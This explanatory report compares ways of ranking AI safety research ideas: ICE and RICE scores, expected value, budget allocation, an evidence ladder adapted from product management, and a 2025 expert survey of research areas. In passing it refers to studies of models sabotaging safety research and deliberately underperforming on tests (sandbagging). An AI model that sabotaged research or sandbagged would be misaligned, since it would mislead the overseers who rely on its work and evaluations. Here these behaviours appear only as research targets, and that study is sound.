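# Prioritising AI safety research ideas: scores, expected value and portfolio allocation

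## What it means to rank research ideas

Research prioritisation is the choice of which research ideas to pursue when there aren't enough people, money or time for all of them. In AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, both researchers picking their next project and funders reading applications face this choice. Many people make it by discussion and instinct. Formal methods replace part of that judgement with arithmetic. They combine ratings into a score, estimate what each idea is worth, or divide a budget among several ideas. All of them start from numbers that somebody guessed or measured, and much of the dispute over the methods is about which of those numbers to trust.

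The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched a global fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Institute assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then reviewed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

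The Institute will find out what the 60 funded projects produce but will learn very little about the 740 or so it rejected. Some rejected applicants may find money elsewhere and produce results, though with a different budget and perhaps a different plan. The rest will leave nothing to observe, so a funder that turned down the best idea would get no sign of the mistake. Applicants also can't count on a second try soon, since UK AISI now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

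Choosing a single project is a smaller version of the same problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, drew on 93 project ideas that researchers had pitched to fellows at the AI company Anthropic. Each project was meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. The fellowship also lasts four months, so a fellow who picks a weak project has little time to start another.

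### Why the benefit is hard to see

UK AISI describes alignment research as finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without damaging side effects, while people can still supervise and control them. Evaluation research develops tests for AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of an AI model or system, before or after deployment.

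The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether four models, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, tended to sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where each worked as a research assistant inside a leading AI company. The researchers acknowledge that they used a small set of scenarios, examined only one route to harm, and could not be sure whether the models recognised that they were in a test. A reader can check whether the researchers ran the study properly, but how much harm it will prevent also depends on which models companies build next, whether anyone applies the method to them, and whether some other test would have caught the same problem anyway.

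In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the difficulty comes from missing feedback. Engineers who want a more capable model can change its training and see whether its score on a benchmark (a standard test) improves. In alignment, the result that matters is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action against its makers' intentions, and nobody can safely release a dangerous system to find out. Researchers therefore use measurable proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. They class allocating resources between research directions as a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

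Research ideas are hard to rank even when good proxy scores are available. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studies ten alignment failures on which public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure progress. The team still describes its evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

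There is also no agreed unit of value for safety research, so any unit used in a calculation is someone's choice. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, which suggests that a project's benefit is how much it lowers that combination. But nobody can measure the probability or severity of a harm that has not happened, from a system that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues also describe research into metrics for capabilities and real-world impacts as immature and fragmented.

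Projects differ in how easy it is to tell whether they have succeeded. A team that repeats a published experiment on a newer model will know within weeks whether the result holds, while a team developing a theory of how models form goals may wait years to learn whether it is right. Any method that raises an idea's score when evaluators are more confident in it will tend to rank the repeat experiment higher. This ranking may reflect sound caution or a preference for work that is easy to check.

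### Ratings, probabilities and values

Impact is how much good an idea would do if it worked, usually guessed on a scale such as 1 to 10. Ease is a rating that is higher for ideas that need less time and money. Instead of using ease, some methods divide by effort, which is often counted in person-months (one person's work for one month).

Confidence can mean two things, which are easily confused. Self-reported confidence is how sure raters say they are of their own ratings. Evidence-based confidence is a value that a fixed rule assigns based on the kind of evidence behind an idea, regardless of how sure the rater feels. For example, the rule might assign a low value to an untested opinion and a high value to a successful experiment.

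The ICE score is the product of impact, confidence and ease. The RICE score multiplies reach (how many people an idea affects), impact and confidence, and divides the result by effort. In a weighted factor model, the rater scores an idea on several criteria, multiplies each rating rᵢ by a chosen weight wᵢ, and adds the results (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …). Strong ratings can make up for a rating near zero in a sum, but not in a product, where it pulls the total towards zero however good the others are.

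Funders who compare whole problems or fields often ask about importance (how much solving the problem matters), tractability (how far added resources would advance it) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). What these ratings measure depends on how the questions are worded. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tied importance to a significant reduction in the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. For tractability, they asked whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. They acknowledge that this framing disadvantages slower research.

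Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, or p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … An idea with a one-in-ten chance of producing 100 units of value, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10 units. The probability of success is different from a rater's confidence in that estimate. One rater can be very sure that an idea has only a 5% chance of success, while another can put the chance at 50% because they don't know how likely it is.

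Shrinkage means moving an uncertain estimate towards the average of similar ideas, and moving it further the less reliable it is. This guards against overrating, which is often part of why an idea reaches the top of a long list. Value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, for instance by running a two-week pilot. If no possible result would change the decision, the pilot has no value for that decision.

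### A list, an estimate and a budget

People use "prioritisation" for at least three different products. One is a ranked list, which gives only an order. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, ranked areas of technical research by importance times tractability. The order doesn't show whether the top idea is worth slightly more than the next or a thousand times as much. A funder can still work down the list until the money runs out, which is reasonable if the ideas cost roughly the same and do not duplicate one another.

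An estimate of value gives the amount each idea is worth, in some unit. A funder can use these estimates to weigh an idea's value against its cost, and to compare it with ideas that were never on the list. The funder can also derive a ranking from the estimates, but could not recover the estimates from a ranking alone. Estimating value requires more inputs than ranking does, and there are many more ways to be wrong by a factor of ten.

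Portfolio allocation means dividing a budget over several ideas rather than funding from the top of a ranked list. It depends on each idea's marginal value, which is the value added by the next unit of money or time. A team's first £100,000 may pay for its key experiment, while its fifth £100,000 may pay for little more than a longer paper. A funder who knew these values would give each pound to the project that gained most from it, and would end with the last pound adding about the same value in any project. This rule works for projects that can use money in small steps, but fails for a project that needs a full year of work before it yields anything. The Alignment Project's grants differed in size by as much as twentyfold, so its reviewers had to decide how much to give each project as well as how to rank them.

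### Agreement and accuracy

Any number used in these methods can be tested separately for agreement between judges and for accuracy. Inter-rater agreement is the share of cases in which two people, judging the same ideas independently, prefer the same one. A number is accurate if it matches what happens once somebody does the work.

Judges can agree closely and still all be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. Suppose two judges compare pairs of ideas, each picks the better one with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability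 p² + (1 − p)². This is 68% for both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, so two judges who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Judges who trained together or follow the same fashions make the same mistakes, which can raise agreement without improving accuracy.

Low agreement is more informative because it limits how accurate judges can be. If one idea in a pair is better and two judges pick differently, one of them is wrong. Judges who agree on half the pairs therefore cannot average better than 75% accuracy, even if they are right every time they agree. This limit is a concern for safety research, where Baig and colleagues found initial agreement of 53% between experienced researchers, close to chance. The limit assumes that both judges mean the same thing by "better", since two people who want different things from research can disagree without either making a factual error.

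Accuracy is much harder to test, because ratings have to be compared with outcomes. Funders normally observe outcomes only for the ideas they chose, and even then they have to rely on something visible, such as an experimental result or a publication. They can check whether the ideas they chose did well, but to learn whether the low-rated ideas would have done better, someone has to carry out several of those too.

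### An invented example

The following case is fictional, and so is every figure in it. A small team has 10 person-months to spend and three ideas.

Idea A is a test to detect models that underperform on purpose, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging. They note that researchers have observed it in experiments. Sandbagging matters because a developer who underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards.

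Idea B is a new method for reading a model's goals from the numerical activity inside its network. Bengio and colleagues write that existing techniques of this kind rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when misused. The team therefore gives the idea a small chance of working and a very large value if it does.

Idea C is to replicate a published result about monitoring on newer models. Monitoring means checking a model's outputs for signs of misbehaviour. The replication will probably succeed but will not change much.

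| Idea | Impact (1–10) | Confidence (1–10) | Ease (1–10) | Chance of success | Value if successful (units) | Time needed (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: test for deliberate underperformance | 6 | 5 | 7 | 40% | 50 | 4 |
| B: reading goals from a model's internals | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 10 |
| C: repeat of a monitoring result | 3 | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10 | 2 |

The confidence column lists self-reported confidence. Value is in arbitrary units that are the same for all three ideas, and an idea that fails produces no value. The ratings and estimates were made separately for the same projects and may lead to different choices. The budget can cover either idea B alone or ideas A and C together.

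## ICE and RICE: scores borrowed from product teams

The invented team has already rated ideas A, B and C for impact, confidence and ease. The simplest way to rank them is to multiply each idea's three ratings, which gives its ICE score. The method comes from software companies, where product teams decide what to build or change next. Like safety researchers, these teams have more ideas than time, but they can often see within weeks whether customers use what they built. Safety researchers rarely get such direct feedback.

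### Where the scores come from

*The original growth hacker reveals his secrets*, from Lenny's Newsletter, credits ICE to Sean Ellis, a former head of growth at Dropbox and Eventbrite. Ellis wanted people from across a company to suggest experiments. In an interview that Coconote transcribed, he says that people get upset if nobody can tell them why their idea wasn't chosen, and that a systematic comparison gives them a reason.

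Each of the three ratings runs from 1 to 10, so scores range from 1 to 1,000. In the podcast episode *Growth Snack*, Ellis and Garr (2022) describe the perfect idea as one with a 10 on all three, and say such ideas are extremely rare. Ellis bases confidence on the yes-or-no question of whether the experiment will achieve its goal, which makes it close to a probability of success, although he admits that the number is often a guess.

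Ellis also says he has often misjudged impact. His team once gave a 4 to an idea that roughly doubled the number of sales leads. He uses ICE to make a shortlist, then discusses the remaining ideas on their merits, without the scores. Garr, his co-host, says the method failed for him when he automatically chose the idea with the top score.

Users of ICE don't all calculate it the same way. calv.info's *Hacking Growth*, a set of notes on Ellis's book of that name, averages the ratings. A new homepage with ratings of 8, 5 and 2 averages 5, the same as an idea with three 5s. If the team multiplies the ratings instead, the homepage gets 80 and the other idea gets 125.

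Sean McBride, a product manager at the software company Intercom, described a variant in Intercom's *RICE* (2018):

RICE = reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort

Reach is the number of people or events that a project affects in a set period, and McBride prefers real measurements for it. Impact is the effect on each person, with five permitted values: 3 (massive), 2 (high), 1 (medium), 0.5 (low) and 0.25 (minimal). Confidence is 100% (high), 80% (medium) or 50% (low), and McBride calls anything lower a "total moonshot". Effort is the total number of person-months, in whole numbers, or 0.5 for something much shorter than a month. He gives three example projects, and his inputs produce these scores:

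| Project | Reach (customers per quarter) | Impact | Confidence | Effort (person-months) | RICE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 3 | 100% | 2 | 675 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 80% | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 800 |

Project 3 comes first even though McBride suspects that the estimates of its reach and impact are too high and the estimate of its effort is too low. Its lead also depends on rounding. He expects Project 1 to need about a week of planning, one to two weeks of design and two to four weeks of engineering. If one person does each part, the total is four to seven weeks, or at most about 1.6 person-months, which he rounds to 2 because he uses whole numbers. Using 1.6 instead would raise Project 1's score to about 840, putting it ahead of Project 3.

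McBride advises teams to sort the list, look for scores that seem too high or too low, and then either change the estimates or accept that their instinct was wrong. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but a team that rechecks only the scores it dislikes will drift back to the ranking it had in mind before scoring.

Ellis considers reach unnecessary because impact already includes it. Gilad, a product management teacher who recommends ICE, agrees and points out that an idea for a small group of very active users can have high impact with low reach. Reach is even harder to apply to safety research, because a new test adopted by one large developer may affect everybody who uses its models, so the number of direct users would be a poor measure of the benefit.

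### The dashboard and the chatbot

In *Product Discovery With ICE and The Confidence Meter*, Itamar Gilad scores two ideas over five rounds for an imaginary product that helps small businesses support their customers. One idea is a dashboard that shows owners engagement statistics, and the other is a chatbot that automates messages to customers. Gilad made up the example to illustrate his method, so its numbers aren't data on how often ICE picks the better idea.

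His main change to ICE is the Confidence Meter, a table that assigns a confidence value to each common type of evidence. At the start, the product manager, colleagues and managers like the chatbot, and chatbots are fashionable in the industry. Together, this evidence gives the chatbot a confidence of 0.1 out of 10. The dashboard is supported by the product manager's own belief and requests from a handful of customers, which give it 0.5. The table below shows impact, confidence and ease multiplied in that order for each round.

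| Round | New evidence | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opinions and a few customer requests | 5 × 0.5 × 4 = 10 | 8 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 2 | Rough calculations and engineers' estimates | 3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6 | 8 × 0.4 × 3 = 9.6 |
| 3 | A customer survey | 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 | 8 × 1.5 × 3 = 36 |
| 4 | Prototype tests and interviews | 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 | 9 × 2.5 × 2 = 45 |
| 5 | Trial versions for 200 customers each | 8 × 6.5 × 4 = 208 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 |

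In round 2, the dashboard's impact drops from 5 to 3 after a closer look. The engineers now expect the chatbot to take 16 person-weeks instead of 20, which raises its ease, and the two ideas tie. In round 3, customers choose one of five possible features in a survey. The chatbot wins with 38% of the votes, against 17% for the dashboard, and its score rises to three times the dashboard's. Gilad would still not build the chatbot, because he considers surveys weak evidence and it would take a lot of work.

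In round 4, 10 customers try prototypes, and the team interviews 20 survey respondents by phone. Eight of the 10 customers find the dashboard useful and understand it easily. Nine say they would use the chatbot, but they struggle with the prototype, and some worry that automatic replies would offend their own customers. The dashboard now scores higher than the chatbot. If the team went strictly by the scores, it would drop the chatbot at this point, but it decides to keep testing both.

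The trials in round 5 settle the choice in favour of the dashboard. Of the 200 customers offered the chatbot, 167 turn it on and only 24 still use it two weeks later. Making the chatbot useful would take at least 40 to 50 more person-weeks. Of another 200 customers offered the dashboard, 87% use it, many every day.

The Confidence Meter makes it harder to win an argument through enthusiasm alone, but still leaves room for judgement. The same survey raised the dashboard's confidence by 0.2 and the chatbot's by 1.1, so someone had to decide how strongly the result supported each idea. The last round also shows that the meaning of "confidence" is ambiguous. The team knows far more about the chatbot after the trial than before, yet confidence drops from 2.5 to 0.5. Gilad explains that the chatbot would need such a thorough redesign that the earlier user study no longer applies. If the team had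 kept the design and read confidence as certainty about the impact rating, confidence would have gone up, and a well-documented failure would have scored higher than an untested one.

### What multiplication assumes

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(ICE) = log(impact) + log(confidence) + log(ease)

Ranking ideas by ICE gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logs of their three ratings. A factor therefore affects the ranking through the ratios between its values, and the factor with the widest ratios tends to decide the order. If the three ratings vary independently across a list of ideas, the variance (a measure of spread) of the log scores is the sum of the variances of the three logs. If every idea gets a 7 for ease, ease has no effect on the order.

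In Gilad's example, confidence varies 65-fold (from 0.1 to 6.5), impact 4.5-fold (2 to 9) and ease fourfold (1 to 4). The dashboard's score grows about 21-fold between the first and last rounds, mostly because confidence rises 13-fold. Impact grows only 1.6-fold and ease stays the same.

Even so, confidence never reverses the order of the two ideas. If the scores used only impact and ease, the dashboard would lead 20 to 16 in round 1, the chatbot would lead 24 to 12 in rounds 2 and 3, and the dashboard would lead again in rounds 4 and 5. Confidence changes the result only in round 2, where it turns the chatbot's lead into a tie. It has little effect because the team tests both ideas at the same time, which keeps their confidence values fairly close until the last round. A real list would mix new ideas with well-tested ones, and there confidence could reverse the order. An opinion with a confidence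 of 0.1 would score 10 even if it had 10 for both impact and ease, while a tested idea with a confidence of 6.5 and only 2 for both would score 26.

RICE works differently because its named confidence levels run only from 50% to 100%. Low confidence can at most halve a score, and raising impact from medium to high cancels that out. Impact has a 12-fold range, and reach and effort have no upper limit, so impact, reach and effort will usually decide the order. McBride doesn't assign a number to moonshots, but a team that entered 5% for one would give confidence far more influence than his named levels do.

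Multiplying ratings also assumes that a 6 is worth twice a 3. Ratios like this are meaningful for time and money, since six months is twice as long as three, but usually not for ratings from 1 to 10. Most people who give one idea a 6 and another a 3 mean that the first is clearly better, and have not checked whether it is as good as two of the second. If the ratings express only an order, a team could replace them with any numbers in the same order without losing information, but the new products could rank the ideas differently. Averaging doesn't rely on ratios, but it assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 9 to 10.

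### Scoring ideas A, B and C

The table below gives the ICE scores for the invented team's three ideas, followed by three variations.

| Idea | ICE score | With A's impact raised from 6 to 7 | With every rating lowered by 1 | With value in units in place of the impact rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: test for deliberate underperformance | 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 | 245 | 120 | 1,750 |
| B: reading goals from a model's internals | 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 |
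| C: repeat of a monitoring result | 3 × 8 × 9 = 216 | 216 | 112 | 720 |

Idea C scores 3% higher than idea A, but adding one point to any of A's ratings, or subtracting one from any of C's, would put A first. Nobody can estimate the impact of a safety project to within one point out of ten, so the team should treat A and C as tied. It could find ties like this by changing each rating by a point and checking whether the order holds.

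Lowering every rating by one turns the 1–10 scale into a 0–9 scale and leaves the ideas in the same order on each criterion. But it reverses the order of A and C's overall scores, and it reduces B's score to zero because B's confidence rating becomes zero. Teams could easily make such a change without noticing, since Gilad uses a 1–10 scale in one article and a 0–10 scale in another.

Idea B comes last in all but the final variation. Even with a 10 for confidence, it would score only 200, still behind A and C. B ranks so low because of the impact scale. The team estimates that B, if it works, would be worth 2,000 units and C only 10, a 200-fold difference. On the 1-to-10 scale, their impact ratings are 10 and 3, so the difference shrinks to about threefold. C more than makes up for that because its confidence rating is eight times B's and its ease rating is 4.5 times B's. When the team replaces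 the impact rating with its estimate in units and leaves the other ratings alone, B moves from last place to first.

That doesn't prove B is the best choice, because the 2,000 units are also a guess. The 1–10 scale keeps wildly high guesses from dominating the ranking, but only by assuming that no idea could be 200 times as valuable as another. A team that believes such differences exist should not use that scale for impact.

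*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, uses a similar score with a wider scale. Participants rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term splits the value equally among all the teams working on the same goal, so a project with three existing competitors gets a quarter of the credit. The conversion lets a top-rated project count for a hundred times as much as a middling one, but it also gives individual enthusiasts a lot of influence. Suppose two raters each give one project a 4, while another project gets a 5 and a 3. Both projects average 4 on the original scale. After the conversion, the first project's scores become 10 and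 10, which average 10, while the second's become 100 and 1, which average 50.5.

### Does the confidence factor favour safe projects?

In Smart Bear's *Lost confidence*, published as an unfinished draft, Jason Cohen argues that confidence does not belong in a score. He criticises RICE and a similar formula called RPS. He complains that RICE can give the same score to a small improvement that a team is sure it can deliver and a large, valuable feature with some risk. Teams are almost always more confident about small projects, so he expects the formula to steer them away from the most valuable work. He would leave confidence out of the score, build any clear winner, and use confidence only to break ties.

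Cohen also doubts the confidence score. A confidence of 30% would mean something if teams recorded their predictions and later checked how often they came true. He thinks teams don't do this, and that a company releasing a few major features a year would have too few results to learn from anyway. A safety team that completes two projects a year also has too few results.

The two features can be equally strong, although Cohen says they can't. If confidence is an accurate probability of success, a certain gain of one unit and a 50% chance of two units have the same expected value, so a formula should score them equally. Confidence is a problem when it only records how sure somebody feels. Multiplying by it then works like a crude form of shrinkage, but it pulls a doubtful idea towards zero instead of towards the average of similar ideas.

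ICE does favour small projects in the invented example, but confidence is only part of the reason. Under Cohen's procedure, the team would multiply impact by ease and get 42 for A, 20 for B and 27 for C. This removes C's advantage and makes A the clear winner, but the ambitious idea, B, stays last. The ICE formula lowers B's score fully for being difficult and unlikely to work, but raises it only slightly for its much larger benefit. Widening the impact scale would help B more than dropping confidence would.

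Gilad addresses the same worry about safe, easy ideas, though he does not mention Cohen. He thinks a team should test a low-confidence idea further before committing to it, rather than discard it. He imagines a choice between building an online community for a product's users and shortening its file upload process. The community could have a very large impact, but only opinion and fashion support it. Users have asked for the shorter process, and early tests of it went well. A team that can pick only one should shorten the upload process, and it can keep investigating the community idea.

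His reply is convincing when a quick test is possible. If the team carries out A and C, it has four person-months left, which is too little for B but may be enough for a pilot. For example, the team could train a small model to pursue a known goal and see whether the new method recovers that goal from the model's internal activity. The team wouldn't find this plan by comparing ICE scores, because each score is for a complete project.

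A successful pilot of a safety research idea would be weaker evidence than Gilad's product trials. A team that finds 24 of 167 customers still using a chatbot after two weeks has measured something very close to what it cares about. But a safety method that works on a small model with an implanted goal may fail on a large model that acquired its goals in ordinary training.

Gilad also suggests that a company has little reason to care whether its growth comes from one big idea or five smaller ones. This argument transfers less well to safety research. A company can add up revenue from several features, but five repeats of known monitoring results may not replace one method that reveals what a model is trying to do. He also recommends a separate track, with its own resources, for very large and risky ideas. That is good advice for a safety funder, and it implies that a single ICE list handles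 such ideas badly.

### Scores of this kind in AI safety

No AI safety research team appears to have published a ranking of its own research ideas by ICE or RICE. The closest use under either name is in Future AGI's *How We Prioritize*, which explains how the AI company chooses product features. Staff rate impact, confidence and effort as high, medium or low, then decide by judgement without a formula. The company says that spreadsheets create "an illusion of objectivity". It gets some of its ideas from new techniques in the AI safety community, but it is choosing features for a commercial product.

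Safety researchers have published related scores under other names. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses one to decide which doubt to investigate first. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a defeater is a reason to doubt part of that argument. In the paper's example, one defeater is that novel cyber-attacks might go undetected for many weeks, and the other is that decision-makers under pressure might not follow a shutdown protocol. The score adds two weighted ratings and divides by the effort needed to confirm or refute the doubt. This gives (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 for the defeater labelled D1 and 0.85 for D2, so the team would start with D1.

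This example has an advantage over most uses of ICE because the paper defines impact explicitly, as how much confidence in the safety case's main claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. The paper also recommends varying the weights to see how the scores change. However, the score only compares doubts within one argument and doesn't show whether that argument deserves the effort.

### An evidence ladder for research ideas

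The Confidence Meter is the most useful part of these methods to borrow, but its categories (customer requests, surveys, product trials) don't fit research. The ladder below is this report's adaptation of Gilad's meter for safety research. Its values follow those in his dashboard example, and nobody has tested them against research results.

| Type of evidence | What it requires | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
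| Opinion | Researchers or funders think the idea is promising | 0.1 |
| Argument | Someone has written down why it should work, and critics have had a chance to respond | 0.5 |
| Related result | A similar method has worked, or the same method has worked on other models | 1.5 |
| Pilot | A small version of the idea itself has worked | 3 |
| Replication | An independent team has repeated the pilot and got the same result | 6.5 |

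Idea C would get 1.5, since the monitoring method has already worked on older models. The team gave it an 8, probably because they were rating their chance of completing the experiment. B would get 0.5 because it has an argument behind it. A is harder to score because there is good evidence that the problem exists, but this doesn't show that the team's test would detect it.

If the team counts evidence about the problem, A also gets 1.5 and scores 63, ahead of C's 40.5. If it counts only evidence about the proposed method, A gets 0.5 and scores 21, behind C. B scores 10 either way. Two people using the ladder can still disagree over A and C, but they can settle it by agreeing on a rule and reading the relevant papers, which they couldn't do with self-reported scores of 5 and 8.

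The gaps between the values are still a matter of choice. A 65-fold range suits a team deciding which project to carry out in full, because it keeps untested ideas from ranking highly on optimism alone. A funder looking for early ideas would do better to narrow the range, or to use the ladder only to decide which ideas need a pilot. Otherwise established topics will rank highest just because more people have worked on them.

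The ladder also measures only whether a method works. A replicated test of whether a model deliberately underperforms could score 6.5 and still prevent no harm if developers never use it. The impact rating has to account for that risk, and that rating is still a guess at every level of the ladder.

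## The 2025 IAPS survey: importance times tractability

At every level of the evidence ladder, impact is still a guess. One way to improve it is to average the guesses of many people who know the field. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research in a survey published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group.

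The survey's two ratings, importance and tractability, come from an older framework for comparing problems as different as malaria and climate change. The survey omits the framework's third factor, neglectedness.

### A formula whose units cancel

According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, then derived a formula for the expected benefit of each dollar spent on research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. His work led to the version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing a career:

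good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three terms in brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability. The percentages cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1 million units, $10 million a year is already spent on it, and doubling that spending would solve 10% of it. Each percentage point solved is then worth 10,000 units, each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1 of a percentage point, and one dollar raises resources by 0.00001%. Multiplying these gives 0.01 units per extra dollar. If $1 billion a year were already spent on the problem, and doubling it still solved 10%, an extra dollar would do a hundredth as much good.

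In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt called this factorisation mathematically trivial, since he only added terms that cancel. He defended it because the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. He also compared choosing a problem to mining for gold, where the first miner should go to a small patch with gold on the surface and the next ten to a larger seam that takes more digging. The formula shows where the next dollar should go, which can differ from where most of the money should eventually go.

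80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Combating malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Whoever divides a field into areas therefore has some influence over which area ranks first.

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote, is an early use of the framework on safety research. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The authors gave each research area up to three dots for each factor. All four areas under the alignment heading have three dots each for importance and neglectedness, so they differ only in tractability. Three have two dots for tractability, and the last, automated moral philosophy research, has one.

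The dot ratings are also coarse. Nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, yet it received the same neglectedness rating as research on honest AI, which Hendrycks expected to become less neglected soon. For work on stopping models from seeking power, the lack of earlier research counted towards tractability as well as neglectedness, because easy results remained. The precise definitions in the formula are meant to prevent this kind of double counting.

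### What the experts rated

O'Brien and colleagues invited 470 researchers on 21 December 2024 and another 45 in February, the latter from fields with few replies. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 had rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10%. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then rated the areas within them. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know" or skip the area.

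The importance statement assumes success. Respondents judged whether solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm means more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. For the tractability statement, they judged whether "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges".

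The researchers then calculated what they call a promise score:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The survey ranked 76 areas and left out another 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either question. The excluded areas include tests of whether AI can automate AI research and every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and systems other than language models. Their exclusion is not evidence of how good they are.

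The five highest-ranked areas are below, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns (forecasting which abilities appear as models grow) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
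| Oversight and monitoring of agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves) | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Some areas scored well on importance but much lower on tractability. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who can reach a model and how, had the largest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) scored 4.50 and 3.25. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored 4.25 and 3.25.

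A low tractability rating means that respondents doubted $10 million would produce much progress in two years. They might have been much more optimistic about $100 million over five years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for the security areas on this list.

*AI Security Priorities*, the agenda that scores projects by cost-effectiveness, shows a similar pattern in security research. Irregular's summary of it, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, reports that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. Irregular lists the ten most important priorities separately from the ten most cost-effective, so readers can still see important priorities that are hard to carry out. Access control is 44th in the IAPS ranking.

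### Does evaluation really outrank theory?

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. Six of their top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the bottom three concern the mathematics of how neural networks learn. But each of the bottom three received only three ratings, as did some of the areas at the top.

The areas with the most ratings are a fairer test. All five areas with at least 14 ratings on both questions are about evaluation or closely related experiments, and their promise scores run from 15.45 to 18.59. The six areas in the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety have 10 to 12 ratings each and score between 8.04 and 13.06. The lowest score among the first five is well above the highest theory score, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few raters.

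The two-year limit explains part of the difference, because theoretical research is slow. The evaluation areas average 4.04 for tractability and the theory areas 3.04. But theory also scored lower on importance, at 3.50 against 4.09, even though respondents were told to assume success when rating it. They apparently doubted that solving these theoretical problems would prevent much harm.

However, respondents disagreed strongly about one of these areas, building verifiable and robust AI architectures, which attempts to design systems whose safety can be proved. Its ratings have the highest variance of any area in the appendix. The standard deviation is about 1.6 for importance and 1.7 for tractability on a five-point scale, so many ratings must lie near the two ends. The average importance rating of 3.92 hides this split between enthusiasts and sceptics, and a funder would learn more from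 hearing both sides argue than from the average.

### How far to trust a rank

The scores for the top three areas rest on three or four ratings for each question. If one of the three people who rated CBRN evaluations had rated their tractability one point lower, the mean would have fallen from 4.33 to 4.00. Promise would have dropped from 20.22 to 18.67, and the area would have fallen from second place to fifth.

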